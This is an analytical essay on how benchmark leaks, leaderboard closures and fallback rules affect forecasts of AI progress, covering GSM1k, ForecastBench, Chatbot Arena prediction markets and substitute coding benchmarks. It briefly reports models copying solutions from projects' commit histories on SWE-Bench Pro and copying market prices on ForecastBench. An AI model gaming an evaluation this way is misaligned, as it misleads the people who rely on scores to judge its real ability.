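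Leaks may matter most on difficult tasks. *BenchChecker* (2026) excluded contaminated cases from SWE-bench Verified, and the scores of the top ten systems fell by up to 11.8% of their original value. On tasks rated as one to four hours of work, all ten scores fell by more than 20%, compared with less than 10% on tasks rated as under an hour.

Another way to detect contamination is to compare a model's scores on material from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. *Task Contamination* (2023) divided datasets into those released before and after 2021 and compared models' scores with what they would get by always choosing the most common answer. An advantage on the older datasets suggests a leak, but the newer ones may be harder. Training cutoffs are also unreliable. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn that estimated cutoffs may be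 wrong and that later stages of training can add more recent information.

### Rebuilding a test with new questions

Researchers can measure how much a leak matters by writing a new test of the same difficulty and checking which models do worse on it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, which had been public since 2021, by writing a new test called GSM1k.

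The researchers hired people to write the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took an assigned number of steps to solve, with the step counts in the same proportions as in GSM8K. Other people solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers threw out any problem where the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, since models struggle more with large numbers.

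They then tested whether the two sets were equally hard. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two older models, trained only on data from before 2021, scored about the same on both sets. If anything, the new set, GSM1k, was slightly easier, so a lower score on it is unlikely to reflect harder questions.

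The most affected models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while leading models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

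A model whose score doesn't drop on the new test may still have seen the old questions. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company had protected only its largest model from leaks. They lean towards thinking that strong models can solve the new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. Small drops are also hard to detect. At a score of 80%, the difference between scores on two tests of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a 2-point drop for one model could easily be chance.

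The closest recent successor, MaxxBench (Lo and Lo, 2026), tests coding agents on 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, with changes to their requirements or starting code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison between original and modified tasks, using four attempts per original task and two per modified task. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

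These drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points are larger than any on GSM1k, but they are weaker evidence of memorisation. The repeat had no controls like GSM1k's human solvers or its two models trained on data from before the original test, so we can't rule out that the changes made the tasks harder. Both models lost a similar amount, as we would expect if the tasks were harder. The paper interprets the drops as a sign that developers had tuned their models to the benchmark, which can happen without the test questions leaking.

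### What a leak does to a forecast

Suppose a model scores 60% on questions it has never seen, but it has memorized 20% of a benchmark's questions and answers 95% of those correctly. If the memorized questions are inherently as hard as the rest, its published score will be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%.

The leak has added 7 points to the score. If scores normally rise by 15 points a year, the model will pass a 67% threshold about 5.6 months early. A question that resolves on the published score will correctly resolve Yes, but that result will mislead anyone who takes it as evidence of the underlying ability.

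The size of the error depends on which questions the model has memorized. The leak adds 19 points if the model would otherwise have got all of them wrong, and nothing if it would have got them right anyway. If the memorized questions are typical of the test, the gain is c(a−t), where c is the share of questions memorized, a is the model's accuracy on those questions and t is its true score. The gain therefore shrinks as models get better.

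The table below shows how this affects a trend when the true score rises by 15 points a year.

| Year | True score | Published score if models always remember 20% | Published score if the share grows from 0% to 20% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 75% | 79% | 83% |

A steady leak mainly shifts the line upwards. It also flattens the line slightly, to 12 points a year, because memorised answers add less as ability improves. A forecaster who extends the published scores will still predict later published scores well. A growing leak makes the line steeper. In the example, the published score rises by 22 points in the first year, and a forecaster who expects the same rise again will predict 89%, which is 6 points above the next published score and 14 points above the true one.

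Some evidence suggests that leaks are growing. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* cites earlier research that found rising contamination, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* argues that the problem recently got sharply worse. The second paper tested only four base models, though, and two of them lost less than 2 points when it marked leaked questions wrong. Leaks affect trends in the best score more than these averages suggest, because a leak makes a model more likely to set the record. ERNIE had the highest average of the four before the correction.

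### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to keep the questions private. *M-GATE* does this, publishing its leaderboard and a few sample questions that are not part of the test. The drawback is that outsiders can't check the questions or reproduce the scores. Private questions can also still leak, because evaluators have to send them to a company's servers to test its models. The GSM1k team held back some extra problems in case this happened. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) adds that a widely used benchmark can lose its value even if developers act in good faith, because they keep whichever methods happen to work on it.

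Regularly replacing the questions keeps old leaks from raising scores, but it can change how hard the test is. If a model improves by 15 points on the old questions and the new ones are 5 points harder, its published score rises by only 10. Matching the difficulty takes work, as GSM1k shows, and few teams that update a benchmark every few months can do that much checking. Testing some older models on the new questions at least shows how much the difficulty has changed.

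ForecastBench avoids leaks by using questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no training set or web page can contain the answers. Every two weeks it releases 1,000 questions drawn from prediction markets, forecasting sites and data series such as share prices. Teams get the questions 24 hours before their forecasts are due.

Like other changing tests, ForecastBench has to adjust for difficulty to compare scores, because superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) answered one set of questions in mid-2024 and today's models answer different ones. Rankings can also shift as more questions resolve. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecaster median on the preliminary leaderboard, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By April, after more questions had resolved, only one still was. A forecasting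 question based on ForecastBench therefore needs to specify which leaderboard counts and on what day.

Good Judgment also objects that models can score well by copying market prices. When GPT-4.5 received the prices in its prompt, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. Good Judgment suspects that other entrants look up live prices, though it offers no direct evidence. It sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the figures for GPT-4.5 come from ForecastBench's own team.

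ForecastBench's scoring rules make copying safer because, until a market question resolves, they compare each forecast with the market's price from the day before. A model that copied the price therefore starts with almost no error. Karger and colleagues partly anticipated this by assigning the market's forecast to any model that skips a market question, so copying scores no better than leaving the question blank. A good score on these questions may still reflect the skill of the market's traders. To judge the model's own skill, a forecaster would need to know how much the model's forecasts improved on the market price.

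## What happens to a question when its leaderboard stops

A test with private, carefully checked questions is still no use to a forecaster if nobody publishes new scores. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ran openly available models through a fixed set of tests. On 14 March 2025, weeks after the company had rescored every model, burtenshaw called the leaderboard "completed, retired, dead" in a post on Hugging Face. Fourrier, who leads evaluation work at the company, says the leaderboard covered about 11,000 models over two years.

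### What forecasters lose

A leaderboard's past results can stay available after it closes. Ai2 planned to keep showing them after archiving its own leaderboards, and Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* holds about 7,000 datasets from an older version of the site. But a closed leaderboard won't provide a score for next year's model from the same harness.

After a leaderboard stops, another organisation can sometimes supply scores for new models. The Open LLM Leaderboard used public tests, so anyone with enough computing power could run a new model on them and compare the result with the archived scores, provided they copied the original setup. Nobody can do this for Chatbot Arena, because its ratings come from users' votes and a new site would attract different voters with different prompts.

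The post announcing the Open LLM Leaderboard's retirement listed other leaderboards to follow, starting with Chatbot Arena. That is reasonable advice for choosing a model, but it wouldn't help someone who had forecast a score on the old site, because the Arena measures which answers people prefer and the old site measured how many answers were correct. Hugging Face later launched a closer substitute for the old site. Dominguez reports in *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* that each benchmark can now host its own leaderboard, which automatically collects results from the pages where people publish models. A question about a single benchmark could move there, but its scores might come from many harnesses.

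A developer can also stop reporting a score while the leaderboard continues. This is less serious if an independent evaluator can still test the developer's models. But it is easier to miss than a leaderboard stopping, because the source still works and the question's fallback clause (the rule for what happens if the source fails) doesn't apply. If a question resolves on the highest published score and the strongest developer has stopped publishing, the question will resolve on an older, lower one.

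### The Arena questions

Chatbot Arena has not closed, but it has changed so much that questions about it have run into many of the same problems.

On 6 December 2024 Good Judgment opened a question on its public forecasting site about which organisation would lead the Arena on 14 November 2025. The rules, set out in *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024), used the leaderboard's "Rank* (UB)" column, where "UB" stands for "upper bound". A model's rank in this column is one plus the number of models that beat it by more than the margins of error, so models with similar scores share a rank. If organisations tied for first place, the one with the higher Arena Score would win, and if they were still tied, the one with more votes would win.

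With that tie-break, the rank column made no difference, and the question was only about which model would have the highest score. That model always ranks first, because no other model can be clearly better, and it wins any tie. Kalshi's *TOPAI*, an early set of contract terms from a US exchange where people trade on future events, used the same ranking but counted a tie as a loss. A company whose model led by 5 points, well within the margin of error, would have won under Good Judgment's rules and lost under Kalshi's.

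On 27 May 2025 Good Judgment added a note to its question explaining that the Arena had changed its site layout and that the question would now be resolved using the "Text Arena" leaderboard. A follow-up question for May 2026, Good Judgment's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025), had opened only four days earlier and needed the same note.

The leaderboard's name also kept changing. Researchers at UC Berkeley launched the site as Chatbot Arena, and it later became LMArena, according to Contrary Research. A company of that name formed in 2025. By August 2026, Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events, was calling it Arena in the market *Best AI model on August 31?*. Kalshi's contract terms send traders to three different places: *TOPAI* to a page on Hugging Face, *AISPIKE* to a site run by LMSYS, the group then behind the Arena, and *TOPMODEL*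 to LMArena. Kalshi had prepared for this by giving the address for convenience, not as a binding term, so the contract survives if the site moves. *TOPMODEL* also lets renamed models keep their contracts, but it still names LMSYS as the agency that publishes the result.

A bigger problem for forecasters is a setting called style control, which adjusts the ratings for how an answer's length and formatting affect users' votes. Good Judgment's note didn't specify whether to use it. By the end of 2025 the leaderboard showed style-controlled ratings by default, judging by the rules of a Polymarket market reposted in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*. Many other markets used the ratings without style control. Robinhood tells traders in *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* to tick "Remove Style Control" before checking the result, and without that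 step they would have seen the wrong ranking.

Switching the setting can change the leader even if it changes the scores only slightly. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) reports that three versions of Google's Gemini 4 led the text leaderboard on 24 November 2026, with scores of 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523. If the switch lowered the first model's score by 12 points more than the second's, the two would swap places. A bet on the first model would then lose, but a bet on Google would be unaffected.

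Good Judgment's first question resolved to Google, which the crowd had given a 93% chance. The missing instruction probably didn't affect this mid-November result, because DeFi Rate lists Google models as the winners without style control at the end of both October and November 2025.

### Kinds of fallback clause

If the Arena did close, the outcome of each question would depend on its fallback clause. There are seven main kinds:

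- Wait for the source to return. Polymarket's main Arena markets stay open during an outage and use the first check after the leaderboard is back.
- Resolve No. Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* does this if the leaderboard becomes permanently unavailable.
- Resolve to "Other". Polymarket's August 2026 market on the best model does this.
- Annul the question.
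- Let the administrator pick another source. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* promises only "another resolution source" and doesn't name it.
- Use a substitute benchmark that the rules name in advance. None of these Arena markets has one, and choosing a good one takes some care.
- Ask a named person or a panel.

Most of the Polymarket rules combine a waiting clause with one of the others but don't define when an outage becomes permanent. A leaderboard that has been down for three weeks might come back the next day. Polymarket's *Next xAI Model*, on the score that xAI's next release gets when it first appears, solves this with a time limit. It resolves No if "it remains unavailable" through the seventh day after release. But "it" could refer to the leaderboard or to the model's score. A trader who expected a high score could lose because the site closed or because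 Arena was slow to add the model.

### Polymarket and Kalshi

A lot of money can be at stake. Polymarket's company market for December 2025 had a volume of $36 million, according to DeFi Rate. The table compares the two platforms' rules for December 2026. Both sets of rules use the text leaderboard with style control removed.

| | Kalshi | Polymarket, as reported by DeFi Rate |
|---|---|---|
| What traders bet on | A named model | A company |
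| Time of the check, 31 December | 10 a.m. Eastern | Noon Eastern |
| Tie-breaks after rank | Score, votes, earlier release | Unrounded score, alphabetical order |
| Leaderboard temporarily down | Kalshi may delay the deadline | Wait for the first check after it returns |
| Leaderboard gone for good | Kalshi decides the payouts | "Other" wins |

Polymarket's rules for a missing leaderboard differ between markets. Its annual and December markets are both bets on which company will lead at noon on 31 December 2026. If the leaderboard had permanently disappeared by then, the annual market would pay people who had bet on the company leading on another source, while the December market would pay only people who had bet on "Other". The wording of the model markets also changed over the summer, from "another resolution source" in Polymarket's *Best AI model on June 20* (2026) to "Other" in the August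 market.

The "Other" clause makes prices harder to interpret because it covers two unrelated outcomes. In the August market, "Other" would have won if the leaderboard had closed or if a model that Polymarket had not listed had taken first place. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the leaderboard will close, and a 15% chance that an unlisted model will lead if it stays open. "Other" is then worth 10% + 0.9 × 15%, or 23.5%. Someone who read that price as the chance of an unlisted model winning would overestimate that chance by more than half.

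Kalshi's model market has no "Other" option, so all its contracts can settle No. This happened in July, September and October 2026, when none of the listed models came first. Polymarket paid out on Anthropic for July and September and on Google for October.

If a result can't be determined, *TOPMODEL* gives the exchange, Kalshi, "the right to determine payouts". Kalshi's letter to its US regulator, *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024), describes this as "a fair payout allocation" between people who bet on each side, in cases such as missing data. The older *TOPAI* terms provided only for a review of the outcome.

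A February 2026 case unrelated to AI clarified what Kalshi might consider fair. Traders had bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the Super Bowl. She appeared on stage during the halftime show but had no microphone. According to the law firm Steptoe, Kalshi froze trading and paid everyone at the last traded price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No, while Polymarket paid Yes in full. One trader who had bet on Yes filed a complaint with the regulator, asking for about $3,700.

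Steptoe advises exchanges to name their sources in advance and limit their own discretion. This advice seems right for leaderboards too, because operators often announce a closure weeks ahead and the platform will know who would gain from each possible replacement.

### Metaculus's default

If a question's author didn't plan for a closure and its source is defunct, obsolete or inadequate, Metaculus' policy is to try to replace the source with "a functional equivalent". Authors can override this policy, for example by writing that the question will resolve as Ambiguous if the source disappears. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* encourage them to think about fallbacks and ask what should happen if the data "stops being published".

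Whether a stopped leaderboard has an equivalent depends on what the question is about. Metaculus separates questions about what a particular organisation will do or publish from questions about a fact for which the source is just a good approximation. "Will a model solve 90% of these problems?" belongs to the second group, because any competent evaluator with access to the problems could answer it. "Who will lead the Arena?" arguably belongs to the first, because another voting site could only show which model leads its own rankings.

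When Metaculus can't find an equivalent, it can cancel the question as either Ambiguous or Annulled, and it scores neither. It uses Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, including when an expected data source is no longer available. Annulled, introduced in April 2023, is for cases where the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has turned out to be false, such as that a source would keep the same methodology. A closed leaderboard would therefore usually lead to Ambiguous, and a rewritten benchmark to Annulled, as happened with FrontierMath Tier 4.

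The policy is sensible, but it leaves forecasters to guess what the replacement would be. It may also be hard to apply. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and working out which leaderboard still running is closest to the discontinued one could easily take longer.

### How the clause changes the forecast

Let s be the chance that the source survives, p the chance of Yes if it does, and f the chance that the fallback clause produces a Yes if the source does not survive. The chance that the question resolves Yes is s × p + (1 − s) × f.

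Suppose a leaderboard has a 90% chance of surviving until the question resolves, and the chance of Yes if it survives is 60%. If the question resolves No when the leaderboard stops, the forecast should be 90% of 60%, or 54%. If the question switches to a substitute benchmark on which the chance of Yes is 40%, the forecast should be 58%, because the 10% chance of a switch adds 4 percentage points. If the question is annulled when the leaderboard stops, the forecast should stay at 60%, because it only counts if the leaderboard survives.

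Paying traders the last traded price, as in the Cardi B case, also leaves the answer at 60%. If the price is x and traders expect to get x back if the leaderboard closes, then x = 0.54 + 0.1x, so x = 0.60. If the administrator picks the source, f depends on a guess about which source they will choose.

These figures assume that the closure has nothing to do with the result. But an operator may be more likely to close a leaderboard once the best models have saturated its tests, which is also when a high score is most likely. If the overall chance of Yes is still 60% and the chance of closure is still 10%, but Yes would be 90% likely in the cases where the leaderboard closes, then the chance of Yes if it stays open is (0.60 − 0.09)/0.90, or about 57%.

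| Fallback clause | Closure unrelated to the result | Closure likelier when Yes is likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve No | 54% | 51% |
| Annul | 60% | 57% |
| Substitute with a 40% chance of Yes | 58% | 55% |
| Pay the last traded price | 60% | 60%, if the price has risen to 90 cents by then |

Annulment now changes the forecast, because it removes the cases where Yes was most likely. The figure for the substitute benchmark is probably too low, since models strong enough to saturate one benchmark should do well on a similar one. If the substitute's chance of Yes in those cases is 70%, the forecast returns to 58%.

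There isn't much evidence on how strongly saturation is linked to a leaderboard's closure. The word "completed" suggests that the Open LLM Leaderboard had served its purpose, but Ai2's notice gives no reason for the closure. The link matters less for a question that resolves Yes as soon as any model reaches 80%, because it will usually have resolved before the scores bunch near the ceiling. The danger is greater if the result depends on the score on a particular day. It isn't obvious that saturation favours anyone in a bet on which company will lead.

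The risk of a leaderboard closing matters more for longer forecasts. On 24 November 2026, Polymarket's price for Google to lead at the end of the month was 97.25%, with Anthropic at 1.45%. That left 1.3% for all other outcomes, so traders can't have been very worried about a closure in the last week. But suppose a leaderboard has a 10% chance of closing each year. It then has a 66% chance (0.9^4) of surviving four years, and a clause that resolves the question No if it closes would lower a 60% forecast to 39%. Someone who saw the 39% without reading the rules would probably think the forecaster was sceptical about AI progress.

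### Asking a panel

A panel of experts can resolve a question even if every leaderboard has closed, because its members can consider whatever evidence is left. Metaculus appoints a similar body, called a Resolution Council, for questions it considers especially important. The council may be a single person, and Metaculus can replace members who become unavailable. But forecasters then have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the event.

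A dispute over the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) shows how large that difference can be. LEAP is the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match for reality in 2030. On average, experts expected 23% to choose "rapid". The institute's report originally presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

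In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, titotal objected that these are different claims, and credited another user, Yarrow Bouchard, with spotting the error. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert also thinks the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress had been rapid, and 20% of the time if it had been slower. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

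LEAP's actual question was about the share of panellists who would choose "rapid", not the chance that "rapid" would be the most popular answer. Suppose that 49 of 57 panellists would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and 13 if it weren't. LEAP scores answers by their squared error, so the best answer is the average of the two numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The post gives this as 20 panellists, or 35%, though these inputs come to about 21, or 37%. If LEAP scored by absolute error, the best answer would be the number for the likelier outcome, 13 panellists or 23%. The same beliefs can therefore lead to very different answers depending on the scoring rule, and it's doubtful that many panellists worked this out during a long survey. One of them, a superforecaster, said he had misread the question.

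The institute corrected the report but defended asking panellists to predict what their peers will say. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so a question about progress itself might never be scored. Ezra Karger, a researcher at the institute, added that he trusts the group more than any one expert. Even if a panellist will say "rapid" whatever happens, that panellist's prediction of the others' answers is still useful, and the institute can reward it if it is right. Karger also considered the effect on the report's main findings small. titotal accepted this as fair, since the problem affected one question of 18.

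Karger makes a good point about scoring, but a single number can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% may think that rapid progress has an even chance and the panel will get it right, or that the panel will answer at random whatever happens. The post's solution is to ask first for the forecaster's own probability of rapid progress, which nobody can score, and then for the probability that "rapid progress" will be the panel's most common answer, which the institute can score. A third question could cover how many panellists will agree that progress is rapid if it really is.

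The problem shrinks if the panel is only a fallback. Suppose a question about rapid progress has another source with a 90% chance of surviving, and the panel decides only if that source fails. The expert who puts the chance at 23% should then forecast 0.9 × 23% + 0.1 × 36%, or about 24%, instead of the 36% that would be right if the panel always decided.

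## How to choose a substitute benchmark

Some fallback clauses leave a person to find a new benchmark, and Metaculus asks only that it be "a functional equivalent". The substitute has to be well made and also suitable for testing a claim that someone made about the original benchmark. *BetterBench* (Reuel et al., 2024) rates 24 AI benchmarks against 46 recommended practices, from design through to retirement. Its checklist is a good way to reject badly made tests, but it rates each benchmark by itself, so it doesn't show whether one can replace another.

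### Eight criteria

A substitute benchmark should measure the same ability as the original, or the forecast becomes a claim about something else. Correlated scores are weak evidence of this because strong models do better at almost everything. Even a coding test and a law test will rank a mixed group of models in roughly the same order. A better check is whether models that score unusually well on the old benchmark for their general level also stand out on the new one. A forecaster should also read ten tasks from each benchmark and write down what it takes to solve them.

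Overlap models, which have scores on both benchmarks, are the main evidence for converting a score on one into a score on the other. The forecaster can count them, leaving out any whose harness changed between the two tests, and check that they come from several developers and cover a wide range of scores. If models typically fall 0.4 logits from the average relationship, five overlap models leave that average uncertain by about 0.18 logits (0.4/√5), or 4.5 percentage points for a score near 50%. Twenty models reduce this to about 2 points.

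The best model should score well above the floor today and still be below the ceiling on the forecast date. A forecaster can check this by converting the best current score to a logit, adding the expected gain and converting the result back to a percentage. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 33.2% when the benchmark launched in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the record was 80.9% by February 2026. The gain was 2.1 logits in 18 months, or 1.4 a year. At the same pace, a best score of 60% would rise to 86% after one year and 96% after two, so such a benchmark would suit a one-year forecast much better than a two-year one.

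Someone other than the benchmark's maker should have checked the tasks and published the results. If nobody has, checking a small random sample can still show whether many tasks are broken. A sample of 20 will contain at least three broken tasks about 96% of the time if 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, but only about 8% of the time if 5% are. The sample has to be random because reviewers who look only at the tasks models fail will find more faults but won't learn what share of the whole benchmark is faulty.

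Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Operators would publish the results of their audits and leak checks, and list any test requirements missing from the instructions. If some tasks are known to be sounder than the rest, operators would also report a separate score for those. This score would be the most useful to forecasters, because they could move a forecast onto the sounder tasks without changing benchmarks.

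A benchmark's resistance to leakage depends on where its tasks and answers are kept, when they were written, and what a model can access while it works. A forecaster should look for a published recall test and check whether the model has web access or can read the later history of the code it is repairing.

The harness should be public and stay the same. OpenAI's 2024 post notes that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original SWE-bench, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the software around the model. The best sign of a usable harness is that a second organisation has reproduced a published score. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) did this for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes matching OpenAI's reported figures for GPT-5.4 and fixing several problems in the testing framework.

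A benchmark's operator should be independent of the developers it ranks and likely to keep running the benchmark. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* presents a test that the company runs on its own code to compare its coding agent with those of Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic. A forecaster shouldn't let money depend on that comparison, even though it may be fair. The operator's recent record is a reasonable guide to whether it will keep the benchmark going. An operator that took three months to score the last major model could easily miss a year-end deadline.

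Finally, the forecast's threshold needs an equivalent score on the new benchmark. Finding one requires overlap models that scored close to the threshold on the old benchmark. If the threshold was 90% and no overlap model has passed 80%, any equivalent will be an extrapolation.

### Where the criteria conflict

A harder test leaves more room for scores to rise, but it often measures something else. OpenAI estimates that most tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) describes tasks that may take hours or days. According to its conference summary, an average solution changes 107 lines across four files, compared with 12 lines in one file on typical earlier benchmarks. Keeping track of a large change is arguably a different skill from finding a small bug, so a forecaster who moves from one test to the other may no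 longer be answering the original question.

Broken tasks can also make a benchmark appear to have more headroom than it does, because a leaderboard doesn't distinguish them from very hard tasks, which models also fail. If 30% of tasks reject every correct answer, a model that solves 64% of the sound tasks will score only 45%. The benchmark will appear to have 55 points of headroom when it has 25. Someone who picks the benchmark with the lowest top score is therefore more likely to pick one with many broken tasks, so the outside audit is most important for the benchmarks that appear to have the most headroom.

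Private tests resist leakage, but outsiders can't check them. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from companies' private code, and the answers aren't on the public internet. The best model succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But a single broken task lowers the highest possible score by 10 percentage points, and nobody outside the company can look for one. Snowflake's test has 65 tasks but little room for improvement, since the best agent solved 62 of them in at least one of three tries.

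Publishing some tasks and hiding others is a sensible compromise, used by SWE-Bench Pro. Its 1,865 problems come from 41 software projects, of which 11 are in the public set, 12 in a hidden set and 18 in a set of companies' own code. The best models scored just under 45% on the public problems and under 20% on the companies' code. A gap like this could reveal that answers to the public problems leaked, but only if the two sets are equally hard. Otherwise, the gap could also come from harder code.

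Few models have been scored on both a new benchmark and the old one, and while a forecaster waits for more, top scores on the new benchmark can approach the maximum. The best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A forecaster who waited those eight months for enough shared models would have been able to link the two benchmarks reliably, but the new one would have had little room left to measure further progress. It is better to run older models on the new benchmark straight away, provided their developers still offer them.

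The harness causes a similar conflict, because keeping it fixed makes scores comparable over time but may hold new models back. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 2.6 logits in eight months, probably in part because evaluators changed how they ran the models. GPT-5 had the top score in Deng and colleagues' paper, at 23.3%. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page lists the same model at 36.3% in initial runs with no cost limit and up to 250 turns. The difference is 0.6 logits, about a quarter of the rise.

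A forecaster should reject a substitute benchmark that measures the wrong ability or whose tasks have not been independently checked, because no calculation can correct for either problem. The other criteria can be traded against each other when they conflict. If few models have been scored on both benchmarks, the forecaster can give a wider range, and if the harness has changed, the forecast can note it.

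### Choosing before the results are known

Because the eight criteria can favor different benchmarks, a person can make a reasonable case for several substitutes. This is harmless before the scores are known, but afterwards it lets the person choose the outcome by choosing the benchmark.

Suppose a question has three plausible substitute benchmarks. There is a 35% chance that all three would resolve it Yes, a 35% chance that all three would resolve it No, and a 30% chance that they would disagree. If the judge picks a benchmark after seeing the scores, the probability of Yes is 65% with a judge who wants Yes and 35% with one who wants No. The choice of judge therefore changes the probability by 30 percentage points, even though either judge can defend the benchmark they picked.

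Even an honest judge who expects rapid progress will tend to find a low score suspicious and look harder for faults in the benchmark.

Switching benchmarks can change how models rank. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a set of tests, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in mid-June 2026, and that its ranking changed. It had a good reason to switch, because some models had been copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of every change to the code. But the switch could have decided a bet on that ranking even if no company had released a new model.

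The simplest protection is to name the substitute when writing the question. The rules should also give the version, the harness and the new threshold, because leaving any of them open gives the judge some of the same freedom. Alternatively, the rules could say how to pick the substitute. For instance, the question could move to the coding benchmark on which Epoch AI has scored the most models in the past year, excluding any that it marks as flawed. Epoch already publishes such warnings, including one on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

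When a question names a substitute early, the best one may not exist yet. A person writing a question about SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 couldn't have named SWE-Bench Pro, which came out in September 2025. The named substitute can also fail, and a question that names only one then needs another fallback clause, or it will resolve on a measure that everybody involved has stopped trusting.

A ranked list of substitutes reduces the risk of having no usable benchmark. If each of two benchmarks has a 70% chance of staying usable and their failures are unrelated, there is a 91% chance that at least one will survive. If they share a weakness, the chance could be close to 70%. The list should therefore include benchmarks built in different ways. It also needs a written rule for removing one, such as when an outside audit finds that more than 10% of its tasks are broken. Without that rule, someone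 still has to decide whether a benchmark has failed, and may do so after seeing the score.

A neutral adjudicator can consider benchmarks that appeared after the question opened and spot faults that no rule anticipated. But as with a panel, forecasters have to guess what the adjudicator will decide, and the adjudicator can't be blinded to the results because most scores are public.

It helps if the adjudicator chooses the substitute as soon as the original benchmark fails, before most of the relevant models come out. If a benchmark fails in February and the question closes in December, an adjudicator who chooses in February can't yet know the next ten months of results. The adjudicator should also have no bet on the question and not work for a company whose models are being tested.

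For most questions, it is better to name a short ranked list of substitute benchmarks and an adjudicator who steps in only if all of them fail. Forecasters can then estimate the chance of Yes on each listed benchmark. For a forecast five years out, the list will probably be obsolete, so the choice of adjudicator matters more than the choice of benchmarks.

### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro

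Even a careful organisation can easily choose a poor substitute, as happened in coding. The original SWE-bench used bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests. Many of the tests were unfair. One required a warning worded exactly as the project's programmers had agreed in a discussion the model never saw.

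To remove such tasks, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three checking each one. They threw out any task in which at least one of the three found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of them. In August 2024 they released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on it, compared with 16% on the original. OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably seen tasks from public code during training.

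By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the record rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs.

They found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the bug report, so a working fix with a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the report didn't mention, such as fixes for two other bugs that the programmers had repaired at the same time. The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

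The audit found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks it covered. That is 59.4% of the audited tasks, but only 16.4% of the full 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly gives the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark. If 59.4% of all 500 tasks were faulty and the faulty tasks were impossible, no model could have scored much above 41%, but the record was already 80.9%.

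With 82 impossible tasks, the ceiling would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. A score over 90%, which *AI and Its Consequences* calls likely, requires solving at least 451 tasks. A model that solved all 418 of the other tasks would still have to pass 33 of the impossible ones.

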